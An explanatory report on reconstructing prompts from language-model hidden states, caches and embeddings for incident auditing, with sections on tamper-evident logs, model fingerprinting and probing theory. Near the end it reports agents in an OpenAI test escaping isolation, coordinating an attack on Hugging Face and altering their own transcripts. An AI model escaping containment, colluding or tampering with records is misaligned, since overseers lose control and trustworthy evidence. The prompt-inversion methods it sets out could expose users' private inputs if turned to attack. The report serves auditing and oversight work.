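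This pattern helps an auditor who wants to know which file or person a prompt named. It is less helpful for instructions like "Delete all but the newest backup", where one small word determines which backups are kept. Replay would also expose an error in that word.

Dong and colleagues are more pessimistic about checking. They say the original input is usually unavailable, which can make it infeasible to tell whether a reconstruction is correct, and they suggest practising on similar texts instead. An auditor with the weights can largely avoid this problem by running the reconstructed text through the model and comparing the resulting hidden states with the recorded ones. The auditor does need to know how large an error to expect from a correct text. Słowikowski and Majewski computed both sides of the comparison at full precision on matching hardware, and hidden states recorded on a different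 machine will not agree to eleven decimal places. The auditor could measure the normal level of disagreement by replaying a few texts whose hidden states it already has.

### Recovering the whole prompt at once

Dong and colleagues, who published their methods before SipIt existed, regarded an exact search over tokens as infeasible and adjusted all positions of the prompt together. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) uses a simple form of this approach and reports that it works well on Qwen3 and Falcon3 models that a client and a server run jointly. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also recover a prompt in two stages, from the activations that one participant in such a system passes to the next.

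For early layers, Dong and colleagues use a version called Embedding Recovery, which starts with a vector of zeros at every position. It runs these vectors through the model up to the recorded layer, measures how far the result is from the recorded hidden states, and uses gradients to adjust all the vectors to reduce that distance. After thousands of repetitions, it replaces each vector with the token whose embedding points in the most similar direction.

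A gradient-based search recovered 52.6% of 479 short prompts exactly from hidden states at layer 2 of the 32-layer Llama-2 7B, but only 6.1% at layer 8. Gradients pass backwards through every layer between the hidden states and the input, and each layer can multiply them. At layer 8, Dong and colleagues measured gradients with a magnitude of around 10¹², which were too erratic to guide the search.

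Token Basis Selection, a method for deeper layers, writes each unknown embedding as a mixture of 4,096 fixed directions and adjusts only the proportions, using a bounding function to limit their size. An older approach adjusted a separate weight for each token in the vocabulary, more than 120,000 per position in Llama-3, and failed completely. Token Basis Selection recovered 48.2% of the short prompts exactly at layer 8, 31.7% at layer 16, 27.4% at layer 24 and 4.0% at the last layer.

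Dong and colleagues suggest that deep layers contain less of the input, but later results indicate that the text is still there and is harder to recover when gradient-based optimisation updates every position at once. SipIt recovers prompts without error at any layer of GPT-2 Small, and Słowikowski and Majewski worked entirely from its last layer.

This approach is attractive because it handles long prompts. It runs 50,000 gradient steps by default regardless of prompt length, although each step takes more compute for a longer prompt. Dong and colleagues took the 25 longest prompts from each of four datasets of medical questions and coding problems, and inverted hidden states from the middle layer of Llama-3 8B. They scored the results with token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered. With the best settings, the average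 scores were 97.9 out of 100 on mental-health questions, 96.7 on general medical questions, and 92.1 and 94.5 on the two coding datasets. The longest prompt, a medical consultation of 4,112 tokens, scored 86.88.

They recovered none of these prompts exactly. The two results are compatible, because a long text offers many chances for a mistake. If the reconstruction has one token per position, a score of 86.88 means about 540 of the 4,112 tokens are wrong. Even a method that independently got each token right 99% of the time would recover a prompt of that length exactly only about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

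The zero rate of exact recovery is also specific to Llama-3. The same method exactly recovered up to 64% of long coding prompts from Qwen2.5-Coder, a seven-billion-parameter programming model, with a token F1 of 99.8. Dong and colleagues suspect that an extra term in Qwen's attention step explains the difference, but they did not test this.

### What an imperfect text can settle

An auditor investigating the deleted accounts could learn a lot from a text with 13% of its tokens wrong. The text would show what the session was about and whether the input contained a web page. If that page told the agent to delete files, the auditor could probably still recognise the instruction, since instructions usually run to many tokens.

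An approximate reconstruction can mislead when a question depends on a single token, because the errors are often near neighbours of the right word. In one of the mental-health prompts, "friend" became "boyfriend", because the two words have similar embeddings. "Old" and "new" appear in much the same contexts, so their embeddings may well be close too. Reconstructing "Delete the old backups" as "Delete the new backups" would reverse the instruction and still look plausible. File paths, amounts of money and the word "not" carry the same risk. An auditor who wants to show that a developer edited a log also needs the exact text, since any discrepancy might otherwise be a reconstruction error.

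Auditors who have the model's weights can correct these errors. They run the imperfect text through the model from the start, and at the first position where the hidden states differ from the recorded ones, they search for the right token, replace the wrong one and continue. In the example above, "friend" was the third most similar token to the recovered vector, so that search would have been short. For the 4,112-token prompt, about 540 positions would need correction. At SipIt's speed on Llama-3.1-8B, that would take roughly eight hours instead of two and a half days. This estimate is also an extrapolation, and it assumes that searching for the right token takes no longer at these positions than at others.

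### Without the weights

An auditor may receive hidden states but not the weights. Dong and colleagues show that such an auditor can train a separate model to translate hidden states back into text if the developer returns the hidden states for texts the auditor submits. They use T5, a translation-style model from Google, and add a component that converts the hidden states into a form T5 can read. The training data are the auditor's own texts, each paired with the hidden states that the target model produced for it.

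This trained inverter recovered 61.4% of short instructions exactly from Llama-3.1-8B. The instructions averaged 26 tokens and were similar to the training texts. Both gradient methods did worse, but they were tested on a different model and a smaller test set. On a separate set of prompts averaging 177 tokens, the inverter recovered none exactly, and its token F1 fell from 96.9 to 72.9.

The method also works on large models. Dong and colleagues trained an inverter for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 on fewer than 10,000 prompts and tested it on the 100 longest prompts of two datasets. On mental-health questions, it reached a token F1 of 90.8 and recovered 2% of prompts exactly. On coding problems, which were rare in its training data, its token F1 was only 60.4. In one failure, it replaced an entire database table with markers for unknown tokens.

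Gradient methods and trained inverters fail in different ways, which affects how far an auditor can trust the result. Gradient methods tend to insert stray symbols or words from other languages, so many of their errors are easy to spot. A trained inverter writes fluent text but can leave out whole sentences, especially from the middle or end of the prompt. If an inverter's output contains no injected instruction, that is only weak evidence that the prompt contained none, because the inverter may have left it out.

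Dong and colleagues also tried to obtain substitute weights. Most models descend from a small number of open ones, and a simple classifier could identify a model's family from its hidden states almost perfectly. They then trained Llama-3 8B to imitate the hidden states of a medical model derived from it, and used the resulting weights to reconstruct the input from the medical model's recorded hidden states. This raised the token F1 on mental-health questions from 32.1 to 43.4, far below the trained inverter's score.

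Access to hidden states on request should allow two better methods, replay and token-by-token matching. Both need only the hidden states that candidate texts produce, and the developer can supply those without releasing the weights. Dong and colleagues assume this kind of access for training their inverter but do not use it for matching. Matching would take a great many requests, and it works only if the developer honestly returns hidden states from the same model that produced the recorded ones.

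### Key-value caches and shuffled records

An auditor may be more likely to find a server's cached keys and values on a disk than its hidden states. The model computes a key by multiplying the hidden state that enters an attention step by a fixed matrix, and in most current models it then rotates the result according to the token's position. If the matrix has an inverse, anyone with the weights can undo both operations and recover the hidden state.

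Luo and colleagues did this for the first layer of LLaMA-7B, where the hidden states are the tokens' embeddings, and recovered the text almost perfectly. At deeper layers, the same calculation recovers only the hidden states that entered the layer, and the auditor would still have to reconstruct the text from those. The calculation is also generally impossible for newer models, including most of the Llama-3 family, because their keys are shorter than the hidden state to save memory.

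The alternative is to match candidates token by token, as with hidden states. Luo and colleagues compute the key for each candidate in batches of 256 and stop when a candidate's distance from the cached key is more than three standard deviations below the batch's average. Each wrong candidate has about a 0.13% chance of passing this test, so if the right token is the 64th candidate, the chance of reaching it without first accepting a wrong one is only about 92%.

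They fixed this by first running known texts through the model to set a threshold for how close a true match should be. On 1,000 real chatbot conversations, ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the text matches in the right order, was then at least 0.977 out of 1 at the first, middle and last layers of every unmodified model they tested. These models had between one and eight billion parameters. An auditor needs the cache of only one layer.

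The same experiments show how much the exact weights matter. Luo and colleagues tried to invert caches from a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B using the original model's weights. The calibrated method scored 0.868 at the first layer, 0.122 in the middle and 0.479 at the last, though they describe the attack as still highly effective. Using LLaMA-7B's weights on a cache from Llama-2-7B failed at every layer. Those two models have nearly the same design, so a matching design does not help when the developer trained the weights separately.

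An auditor with a complete cache can also load it into the model and add the instruction "Repeat the previous content". Luo and colleagues report an average ROUGE-L of 0.42 for this method. The output gives the gist of a conversation, and they say the method still works when the server has discarded part of the cache to save space. The output is the model's generated version of its context, so an auditor should not treat it as a transcript.

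Some systems shuffle hidden states before sending them to an untrusted server, relying on the enormous number of possible orderings to protect the input. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025) describes an attack on these systems that matches vocabulary entries as before. Ritual's *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* explains it in plainer terms. If the system has only changed the order of the positions, the auditor can run each possible first token and compare its hidden state with every row of the record. The matching row belongs to the first position, and the auditor then searches the remaining rows for the second token. This multiplies the number of comparisons by the length of the prompt, which is far smaller than the number of possible orderings.

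### A single vector for the whole text

Much of this research began with text embeddings, which search engines use to find similar documents. An embedding model turns a whole passage into one list of numbers, often by averaging over positions. The list has no separate entry for each token, so a method that matches one token at a time can't recover the text.

John Morris and colleagues showed in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) that one can often recover a text from its embedding. Their system, Vec2Text, uses a model trained to guess the text from the embedding. It then embeds the guess and gives a second model the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between the two, and the words of the guess. According to *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproducibility study, the second model uses these to write a corrected text, which goes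 through the same process.

One round of correction recovered none of the 32-token passages exactly, and 50 rounds recovered 40.6%. Also keeping several candidate texts at each round raised the figure to 92%. The trained models used only the embeddings, so an attacker needs to be able to submit texts to the embedding model but doesn't need its weights.

In these results, the recovered texts' embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the targets after one round (1 means the same direction), yet none of the texts was exactly right. At 0.99, about 60% were still wrong. An auditor using replay should therefore compare the vectors' actual values and not accept a high similarity score as proof that the text is exact.

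*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) applies Vec2Text to newer commercial embedding models. Its data and settings differ from those behind the 92% figure, and it warns against treating its results as a matched replication. It tests only this attack, so a model that resists Vec2Text might still be vulnerable to another.

### Output probabilities and the last hidden state

Morris and colleagues next tried to recover prompts from a language model's probabilities for the next token. Dong and colleagues tested this method on their 479 short prompts to Llama-2 and report that it recovered 25.4% exactly. A related method that used only the model's written replies recovered 16.2%.

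Nazir and colleagues improved on this in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025). A model computes tens of thousands of next-token probabilities from a final hidden state of a few thousand numbers, so a linear transformation can compress the logarithms of those probabilities to the size of the hidden state. This compression lets the inverter use probabilities from several steps of the model's reply. The inverter recovered 60% of code prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. It did less well on Llama 3, and Nazir and colleagues tentatively attribute this to more thorough training in safety and in following instructions.

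If an auditor has only the last token's hidden state on record, they can still use the model's final matrix to compute the next-token probabilities. A trained inverter that works on probabilities can then recover an approximate text, with no guarantee that it matches the input.

No published method appears to recover a prompt both exactly and efficiently from the last position alone. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. This case is hard because the auditor cannot confirm the first token without also guessing all the others. SipIt finds a match for each correct token before moving on to the next, but an auditor with only the final state may have 19 of 20 tokens right and still see no match.

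Checking a complete guess still takes only one run through the model, so an auditor could generate many candidate texts with a trained inverter and replay each of them. The auditor learns little if no candidate matches, but one that reproduces the last hidden state to within the expected rounding error is strong evidence of what the prompt was, at least for prompts short enough for the collision tests to cover.

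### The methods compared

The accuracy figures below come from different models, texts and measures, so they cannot be compared directly to rank the methods.

| Record | Access needed | Accuracy | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record, token-by-token search (Nikolaou and colleagues) | Weights | 100% exact on prompts of 10 and 20 tokens | 1.4 seconds per token on GPT-2 Small, 55 on Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion parameters, at 4 bits |
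| Full record, search with one final check per token (Słowikowski and Majewski) | Weights | Up to 97.5% exact on 10-token prompts | 15 to 28 seconds per token | GPT-2 Small |
| Full record, all positions at once (Dong and colleagues) | Weights | Token F1 of 92 to 98 on long prompts to Llama-3 8B, none exact; up to 64% exact on Qwen2.5-Coder | 50,000 gradient steps by default; the 70-billion model took 7 times as long and 10 times the memory | 70 billion parameters |
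| Full record, trained inverter (Dong and colleagues) | Hidden states for the auditor's own texts | 61% exact on short prompts; token F1 of 91 on long medical prompts to the largest model | Training on thousands of texts or more, then one pass per prompt | 70 billion parameters |
| Key-value cache of one layer (Luo and colleagues) | Weights, plus known texts for calibration | ROUGE-L of at least 0.977 | 2 to 5 seconds per layer on a 1-billion model, before calibration | 8 billion parameters |
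| One text embedding (Vec2Text) | Ability to submit texts to the embedding model | 92% exact on 32-token passages | Training two models, then up to 50 rounds of correction | A commercial OpenAI embedding model of undisclosed size |
| Output probabilities over several steps (Nazir and colleagues) | Probabilities for the auditor's own texts | 60% exact on code prompts to Llama 2 Chat | Training an inverter | Llama 2 and Llama 3 models |
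| Last hidden state alone | Weights | No efficient exact method known | One run to check each complete guess | None |

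## When reconstruction tells an auditor more than an ordinary log

A developer who wants to know later what a model read can keep the text, which takes much less storage than the hidden states. In Llama-3.1-8B, one token's hidden state at one layer takes 8,192 bytes (4,096 numbers at two bytes each), while the token's ID takes four. A million tokens therefore need about 8.2 GB for hidden states at one layer, or 262 GB for all 32 layers, compared with 4 MB for token IDs. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the last-layer hidden states for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would fill 6.7 TB. The token IDs for the same queries would fit into 1.6 GB.

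### Regenerating hidden states from the text

An auditor who has the text and the weights can compute the hidden states by running the text through the model. This is usually faster than the original session, because the model wrote its replies one token at a time but can process a finished transcript in parallel. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) say in *DiFR* that parallel processing often raises throughput three to five times. The auditor can also choose which layer to examine once the subject of the investigation is known, whereas a developer who stores hidden states has to choose in advance.

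The regenerated numbers won't match the originals exactly. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Qwen3-235B produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of the same input, even though it always picked the most likely next token. A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is picked, and that changes the rest of the reply. Replaying a recorded transcript avoids this divergence because the auditor supplies every token, leaving only small numerical differences.

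Ong and colleagues measured these differences on 2,000 queries to Llama-3.1-8B by comparing the hidden states computed during generation with those computed by processing the finished text in one pass. At the 2,048th generated token, the exponent, which fixes a number's size to within a factor of two, matched for 91.5% of all numbers and for 99.5% of the 128 largest in each hidden state. The worst errors were mostly in small numbers, so a probe that relies on large ones should usually give the same result on regenerated hidden states.

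Recomputed hidden states can differ more from the originals in mixture-of-experts models. Which of the model's small networks process a token may depend on other users' requests in the same batch, and a transcript of one session does not include those requests. In that case, the original hidden states contain information that cannbe reproduced from the text and weights. For other models, a developer can remove much of the problem with software that always adds numbers in the same order, which gives identical results on identical hardware. The rounding differences also carry some information. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) uses them to identify the software and type of chip behind a service, but it needs only prompts and replies, which an ordinary log already contains.

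### When nobody kept the text

Reconstruction helps most when an auditor has the hidden states but not the text. A server might crash and leave cached keys and values on a disk, or a monitoring system might save hidden states for its probes and discard the prompts. The auditor could then recover the instruction that led an agent to delete a company's accounts, even if the log is empty.

This depends on luck, though, because anyone who plans to preserve evidence can store the text in about a two-thousandth of the space the hidden states need. If the developer discarded the text to protect users, storing the hidden states defeats that purpose.

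Systems with no records at all should also become rarer in some settings. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from 2 December 2027 for some uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. But Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A log could show that an agent called a deletion tool at 10:02 but omit the web page the agent had just read.

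A cryptographic hash can't fill that gap. The common SHA-256 function turns a text of any length into 32 bytes, and changing one letter gives an unrelated result. An auditor can't search for the text one token at a time, because the hash of a nearly correct guess is no closer to the target than the hash of a completely wrong one. Trial and error can recover only very short or predictable texts. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do, uses this property. It erases the contents of old log entries but keeps the hashes, so an auditor can still verify the sequence of decisions.

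### When somebody may have changed the log

Suppose the log contains "Delete the old backups", but the user insists they wrote "Copy the old backups". The hidden states seem to provide a second record of the input. If someone changed only the log, replaying it through the model will expose the change at the first altered token.

However, anyone with the weights can run the edited text through the model once and save the new hidden states over the old ones. The auditor's replay will then succeed, because it shows only that the text and the hidden states are consistent with each other. Karvonen and colleagues make this objection to every method that checks a provider through its model's internal states. A dishonest provider could write any text, compute its hidden states and pass with a perfect score. In their terms, such a check proves "reconstructability" but not "generation authenticity".

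A full record of hidden states makes partial edits difficult. Removing a sentence from the middle of a session changes the later hidden states, so a forger has to recompute everything after the cut. Security engineers give ordinary logs the same property with a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash. As *aiAuthZ* describes, an insider who rewrites the whole chain can be caught only by comparing it with a copy of an earlier hash that somebody else holds. A full record of hidden states has the same weakness.

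That comparison is easy to arrange for text. At the end of each session, the developer sends a 32-byte hash of the log to an outside party. If the log is later edited, it will no longer match the hash. The method also scales to very large logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a proof of only 3 KB. Sending the full record to the outside party would protect it equally well, but would take gigabytes and let that party read the session.

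Hashing hidden states doesn't work well. Ong and colleagues point out that ordinary cryptographic hashes are incompatible with computations whose results vary slightly from run to run. If even one number rounds differently on the auditor's machine, the hash changes completely. Token IDs can be hashed reliably because they are whole numbers and don't get rounded.

None of these techniques reveals a session that the developer never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao argues that checking completeness requires a record that the agent does not write, and constructs a teaching case in which an agent emails documents for a firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in its chat window and the mail gateway shows that the message went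 out, but the authorization server has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, that email contradicts the firm's claim.

For the deleted accounts, the storage company's own list of deletions could serve the same purpose as the mail gateway. It would show what happened to the files, whereas hidden states show only what reached the model. If the agent read a false list of existing backups, the hidden states contain that false list too.

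### Fingerprints that identify the model

Hidden states can also help show which model processed a text, while a text log alone is poor evidence of that. A customer who pays for a 70-billion-parameter model may not notice if the provider quietly serves a smaller one. TOPLOC, built by Ong and colleagues, creates a compact fingerprint to help detect such a swap. After every 32 generated tokens, it takes the 128 largest numbers from the current last-layer hidden state and encodes them, with their positions, as the coefficients of a polynomial that takes up 258 bytes. A verifier with the model's weights replays the text and compares the numbers.

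The main test counts how many of the 128 exponents differ, with a limit of 38. In honest runs on different graphics processors or with different attention software, at most 28 differed. When a different model had generated the text, at least 125 did. Ong and colleagues also added hidden instructions to the prompt, such as one telling the model always to praise tacos, and found at least 67 differences. They report no errors in these experiments, but warn that minor prompt changes and light fine-tuning are much harder to detect, and that 8-bit computation may be distinguishable from 16-bit only on matching hardware and software.

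Karvonen and colleagues developed a more sensitive fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. The provider multiplies each hidden state by a random matrix that the verifier also has, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few while roughly preserving distances. The verifier does the same with its own hidden states and measures the distance between the results. Activation-DiFR could distinguish the original model from one with weights rounded to 4 bits using two output tokens, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect). In a harder test, the provider had compressed the key-value cache of Qwen3-30B and used a different type of chip from the verifier. Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token for near-perfect detection, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

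Such a fingerprint might even allow an auditor to recover the text. Eight numbers per token at two bytes each would take up 16 bytes, or 128 bits, far more than the 17 bits needed to pick one token out of Llama's vocabulary. If the distances between candidates remain larger than the rounding noise after compression, the token-by-token search could work on the fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues do not test this, and each fingerprint would be four times the size of the token ID.

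The verification schemes mostly assume a provider who cheats to save money. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes a scheme in which the provider must send a 32-byte commitment to features of its hidden states before it learns which positions the verifier will inspect. The scheme rejected all 17 substitutes in tests on models of up to nine billion parameters. A provider could still answer customers with a small model and run the advertised one alongside it to produce the commitment. On Liu's system, the second run alone took 97% as long as honest service, so the provider would gain almost nothing. This gives an auditor little protection against a cover-up, because a developer hiding the cause of an incident would willingly pay for the second run.

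In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) reduce the verifier's work. The provider commits to the hidden states of the whole computation, and the verifier checks selected parts without a graphics processor. On LLaMA2, this adds 0.97% to the provider's running time. They state that the checks on the commitments "do not establish provenance".

Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle show that a reply follows from a given input and model without revealing the weights, but they are far too slow. Ong and colleagues estimate that one such system would take about 23 days to produce the proof for a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model, and another 18 days to check it. Even a perfect proof would not show whether the user typed that input.

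Committing to a record early helps against a cover-up. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the server returns a commitment with every reply, before it knows whether an auditor will ask about it. At that point, the developer doesn't know which session will end in an incident, so it has little reason to forge anything. The commitment covers the scores from which the model chose its tokens, and storing those scores takes about 1 KB per token even for the largest open models. A text hash delivered early has the same benefit. It fixes the exact wording, so it would reveal a change from "old" to "new" that TOPLOC's fingerprint might miss, while the fingerprint ties the text to one model.

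| Record of a million tokens | Size | Recovers the text | Exposes a later change to the text log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | 4 MB | Yes | No, unless another copy exists |
| SHA-256 hash | 32 bytes | No | Yes, if an outsider received it before the change |
| Full record at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 GB | Yes, with the weights | Yes, if the person who changed the text could not replace the record |
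| TOPLOC fingerprints | About 8 MB | TOPLOC does not attempt this | Large changes, with the weights, if an outsider received them before the change |

### When part of the context is missing

A developer may give an auditor a genuine but incomplete log. Suppose an agent deletes files because its system prompt told it to free up disk space without asking questions. If the developer hands over only the user's messages and the agent's replies, the deletion looks like the agent's own idea.

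If the auditor also has the original, full record of hidden states, the omission is easy to detect, because the record begins with tokens that are missing from the log and the auditor can recover them in order. The developer could also delete the hidden states for those tokens, but the remaining ones would still depend on the missing opening. If the auditor replayed the supplied text, the resulting hidden states would differ from the record starting at the first token. The auditor would then know that something came earlier, but identifying it would be much harder, because none of the remaining hidden states corresponds to any one missing token.

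A determined developer can also run the shortened conversation through the model to produce a matching record. The agent's reply is then the best remaining evidence, because the model generated it with the system prompt still in its input. Given only the user's vague request, the model might be far more likely to ask which backups to delete.

Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Token-DiFR, could help measure this. A server normally picks each token with some randomness, derived from a starting number called a seed. A verifier with the weights, the seed and the stated input can recompute each choice. In honest runs, over 98% of the tokens matched, and where they differed there were typically only two or three alternatives. The method could distinguish a model with 4-bit weights from the original within 300 output tokens, again with an AUC above 0.999.

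The experiments tested wrong precision, temperature and seeds, as well as sampling bugs, but not a withheld system prompt. The same method should work when the missing text strongly influenced the reply, but not when the reply would have been the same without it. The method doesn't require stored hidden states. To prepare for a dispute about context, a developer would do better to log the seed and send an outsider a hash of the complete input, including the system prompt.

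### Inputs that are not text

The uniqueness theorem and the token-by-token search both assume that the model's input was a sequence of tokens. Models that accept images usually convert each image into vectors and place them where token embeddings normally go. A developer can also insert vectors found by training, known as a soft prompt, which steer the model as an instruction would but don't correspond to any words. A developer can also add a vector to the hidden states at some layer without changing the input.

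An ordinary log can accurately record every word of a session and still omit a soft prompt, which is not made of words. If a soft prompt preceded "Delete the old backups", the log might contain only those four words. An auditor with the original hidden states could search the vocabulary for a token that reproduces the first one. The search would find none, which would be evidence of an influence that the log left out.

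A failed match has other possible causes, including the wrong weights, a different tokenizer or unexpected rounding. The position where it fails gives some indication of the cause. With the wrong weights, the comparison should fail from the first token onwards, whereas an image or a vector inserted mid-session leaves the earlier positions intact. However, if somebody adds a vector at layer 20 while the model processes the prompt, the hidden states stored at layer 10 for that prompt will be unaffected, so an auditor will not see the change in them.

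The developer can often log these inputs by keeping the image file or noting which vectors were active and at which layer. An auditor can then include them in the replay. Reconstruction is useful when the log lacks this information and the developer has not replaced the original hidden states.

### The evidence after the Hugging Face attack

One investigation gives some idea of what auditors lack in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident.

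The investigators' main evidence was text. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning. Agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and METR could not rule out alterations it had missed.

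Most transcripts were also missing a little activity, partly because the agents' working environments had been reset. To estimate how much, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that they had records of a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Hidden states saved on the servers that ran the models might have filled some of these gaps, but a plain list of the tokens that passed through those servers would have done so too.

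Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. If they averaged three million and the models had hidden states as short as Llama-3.1-8B's, storing every hidden state from one layer would have taken about 32 TB, compared with 16 GB for the token IDs. The investigators already had more text than they could read. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, using roughly $400,000 in free usage credits from OpenAI.

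More seriously, the investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators therefore could not test whether the model would behave the same way in a similar situation. Stored hidden states would also have been hard to use unless someone had already trained a probe or an inverter on that model.

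Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, so the investigators' access was generous by comparison. They read unredacted transcripts, spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received more data when they asked for it, so their collection grew from about 285 transcripts to 1,300. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

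The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the additional access METR wants future investigators to have: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to run classifiers over the training data. If permission to run a model included access to its internals, investigators could compute its hidden states at any layer for any passage in the transcripts, even if nobody had stored them during the incident.

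## Why information that is present may not be information the model uses

Suppose the auditor has the complete text of the session in which the agent deleted the company's accounts, and wants to know whether the model had inferred that these were the only copy. The auditor trains a probe on hidden states from other sessions, half involving a last remaining copy and half a spare one. The probe classifies 95% of new cases correctly, and it classifies this session as "last copy". This result doesn't establish that the model had made the inference and deleted the files anyway, because a probe can detect information in hidden states that the model doesn't use.

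But the session's text included a list of files, and anyone who reads the list can count the copies. If the hidden states preserve the text, they also preserve the list, so the probe may be computing the count itself.

### Every property of the input is in the hidden states

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turned this worry into a general argument. They studied probes for grammar, which decide for instance whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. The probes read the hidden states of BERT, a Google model that researchers use to analyse text. Pimentel and colleagues proposed that such a probe is an attempt to estimate mutual information:

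I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the property and R is the hidden states. The entropy H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, without knowing R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. A yes-or-no property that is true half the time has an entropy of one bit. If the hidden states determine the property, the mutual information is also one bit.

No computation on a piece of data can add information about T, a rule known as the data-processing inequality. The model computes the hidden states R from the text S, so R cannot contain more information about T than S does. If different texts always give different hidden states, one can also compute S from R, so S cannot contain more than R. Together,

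I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S)

and the two quantities are equal, whatever T is. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that hidden states are unique and called the assumption mild. For decoder-only models, the injectivity theorem now supplies a proof under its own conditions. They describe their result as "a cynical statement", because it gives the answer to every such question about the hidden states before anyone trains a probe.

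Nobody would expect a model's behavior to depend on whether the prompt has an even number of letters. "Delete the old backups" has 19 letters and "Delete the old backup" has 18. An auditor with the weights and a full record can recover the tokens with SipIt, look up their spelling, count the letters and report "even" or "odd". This procedure is an elaborate probe, and it is always right when SipIt recovers the prompt exactly. By the definition above, the hidden states therefore contain complete information about whether the number is even, but nothing suggests that the model counted the letters before acting on the prompt.

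The same procedure works for the last digit of the prompt's SHA-256 hash. It also works on a model with random weights, because the theorem covers models before training. Finding that a property is "in" the hidden states is therefore not, by itself, evidence of what a model has learned or done.

### What a failed probe shows

The same equality supports Nikolaou and colleagues' point that a probe's failure does not mean the information is missing, and experiments by Pimentel and colleagues give an example. They compared BERT's hidden states in eleven languages with fastText, which assigns each word the same list of numbers in every context. A hidden state that is unique to its word and sentence identifies the word, so it must contain at least as much information about the word's part of speech as the fastText list does. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven languages, with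 the largest shortfall in Turkish, at 4.2% of the total uncertainty. A true shortfall is impossible under Pimentel and colleagues' assumption, and they attribute the result to the difficulty of learning from a limited training set.

If a probe detects no injected instruction, the prompt may still contain one, and an auditor can recover the text to check. If the instruction is there, the probe may have missed it because the probe was too simple or had too few training examples. The model may also encode the property in a form that is hard to read, which would be a finding about the model. The probe's score alone doesn't distinguish these explanations. This reasoning holds only as far as the saved hidden states identify the input, so it can fail when they are coarsely rounded.

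### Limiting what the reader can compute

The letter-counting probe seems like cheating because it does so much computation. One response is to limit that computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but don't help someone who cannot decrypt them.

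Their measure starts from a family V of permitted readers, such as all linear probes, which multiply each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and add up the results. A reader assigns a probability to each possible answer and pays a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one. H_V(T | R) is the lowest average penalty that any reader in V can achieve with the hidden states, and H_V(T) is the lowest without them. The usable information is the difference:

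I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If the best linear probe can only guess whether the number of letters is even, its average log loss is one bit with or without the hidden states. The usable information is then zero, although the mutual information is one bit. If the best linear probe for "last copy" always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, its log loss is about 0.15 bits, so about 0.85 bits are usable. When V contains every possible function, it again includes the letter-counting probe, and usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

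Usable information also does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing can increase it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting a text increases the information usable by a reader who could not have decrypted it. A model's layers can similarly turn a long file list into one easily read signal for "only one copy". *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures what a reader gains from one source beyond what it already gets from another. An auditor could use it to measure how much a linear probe gains from layer 20 beyond the token embeddings. A large gain would suggest that the layers in between had done some of the counting.

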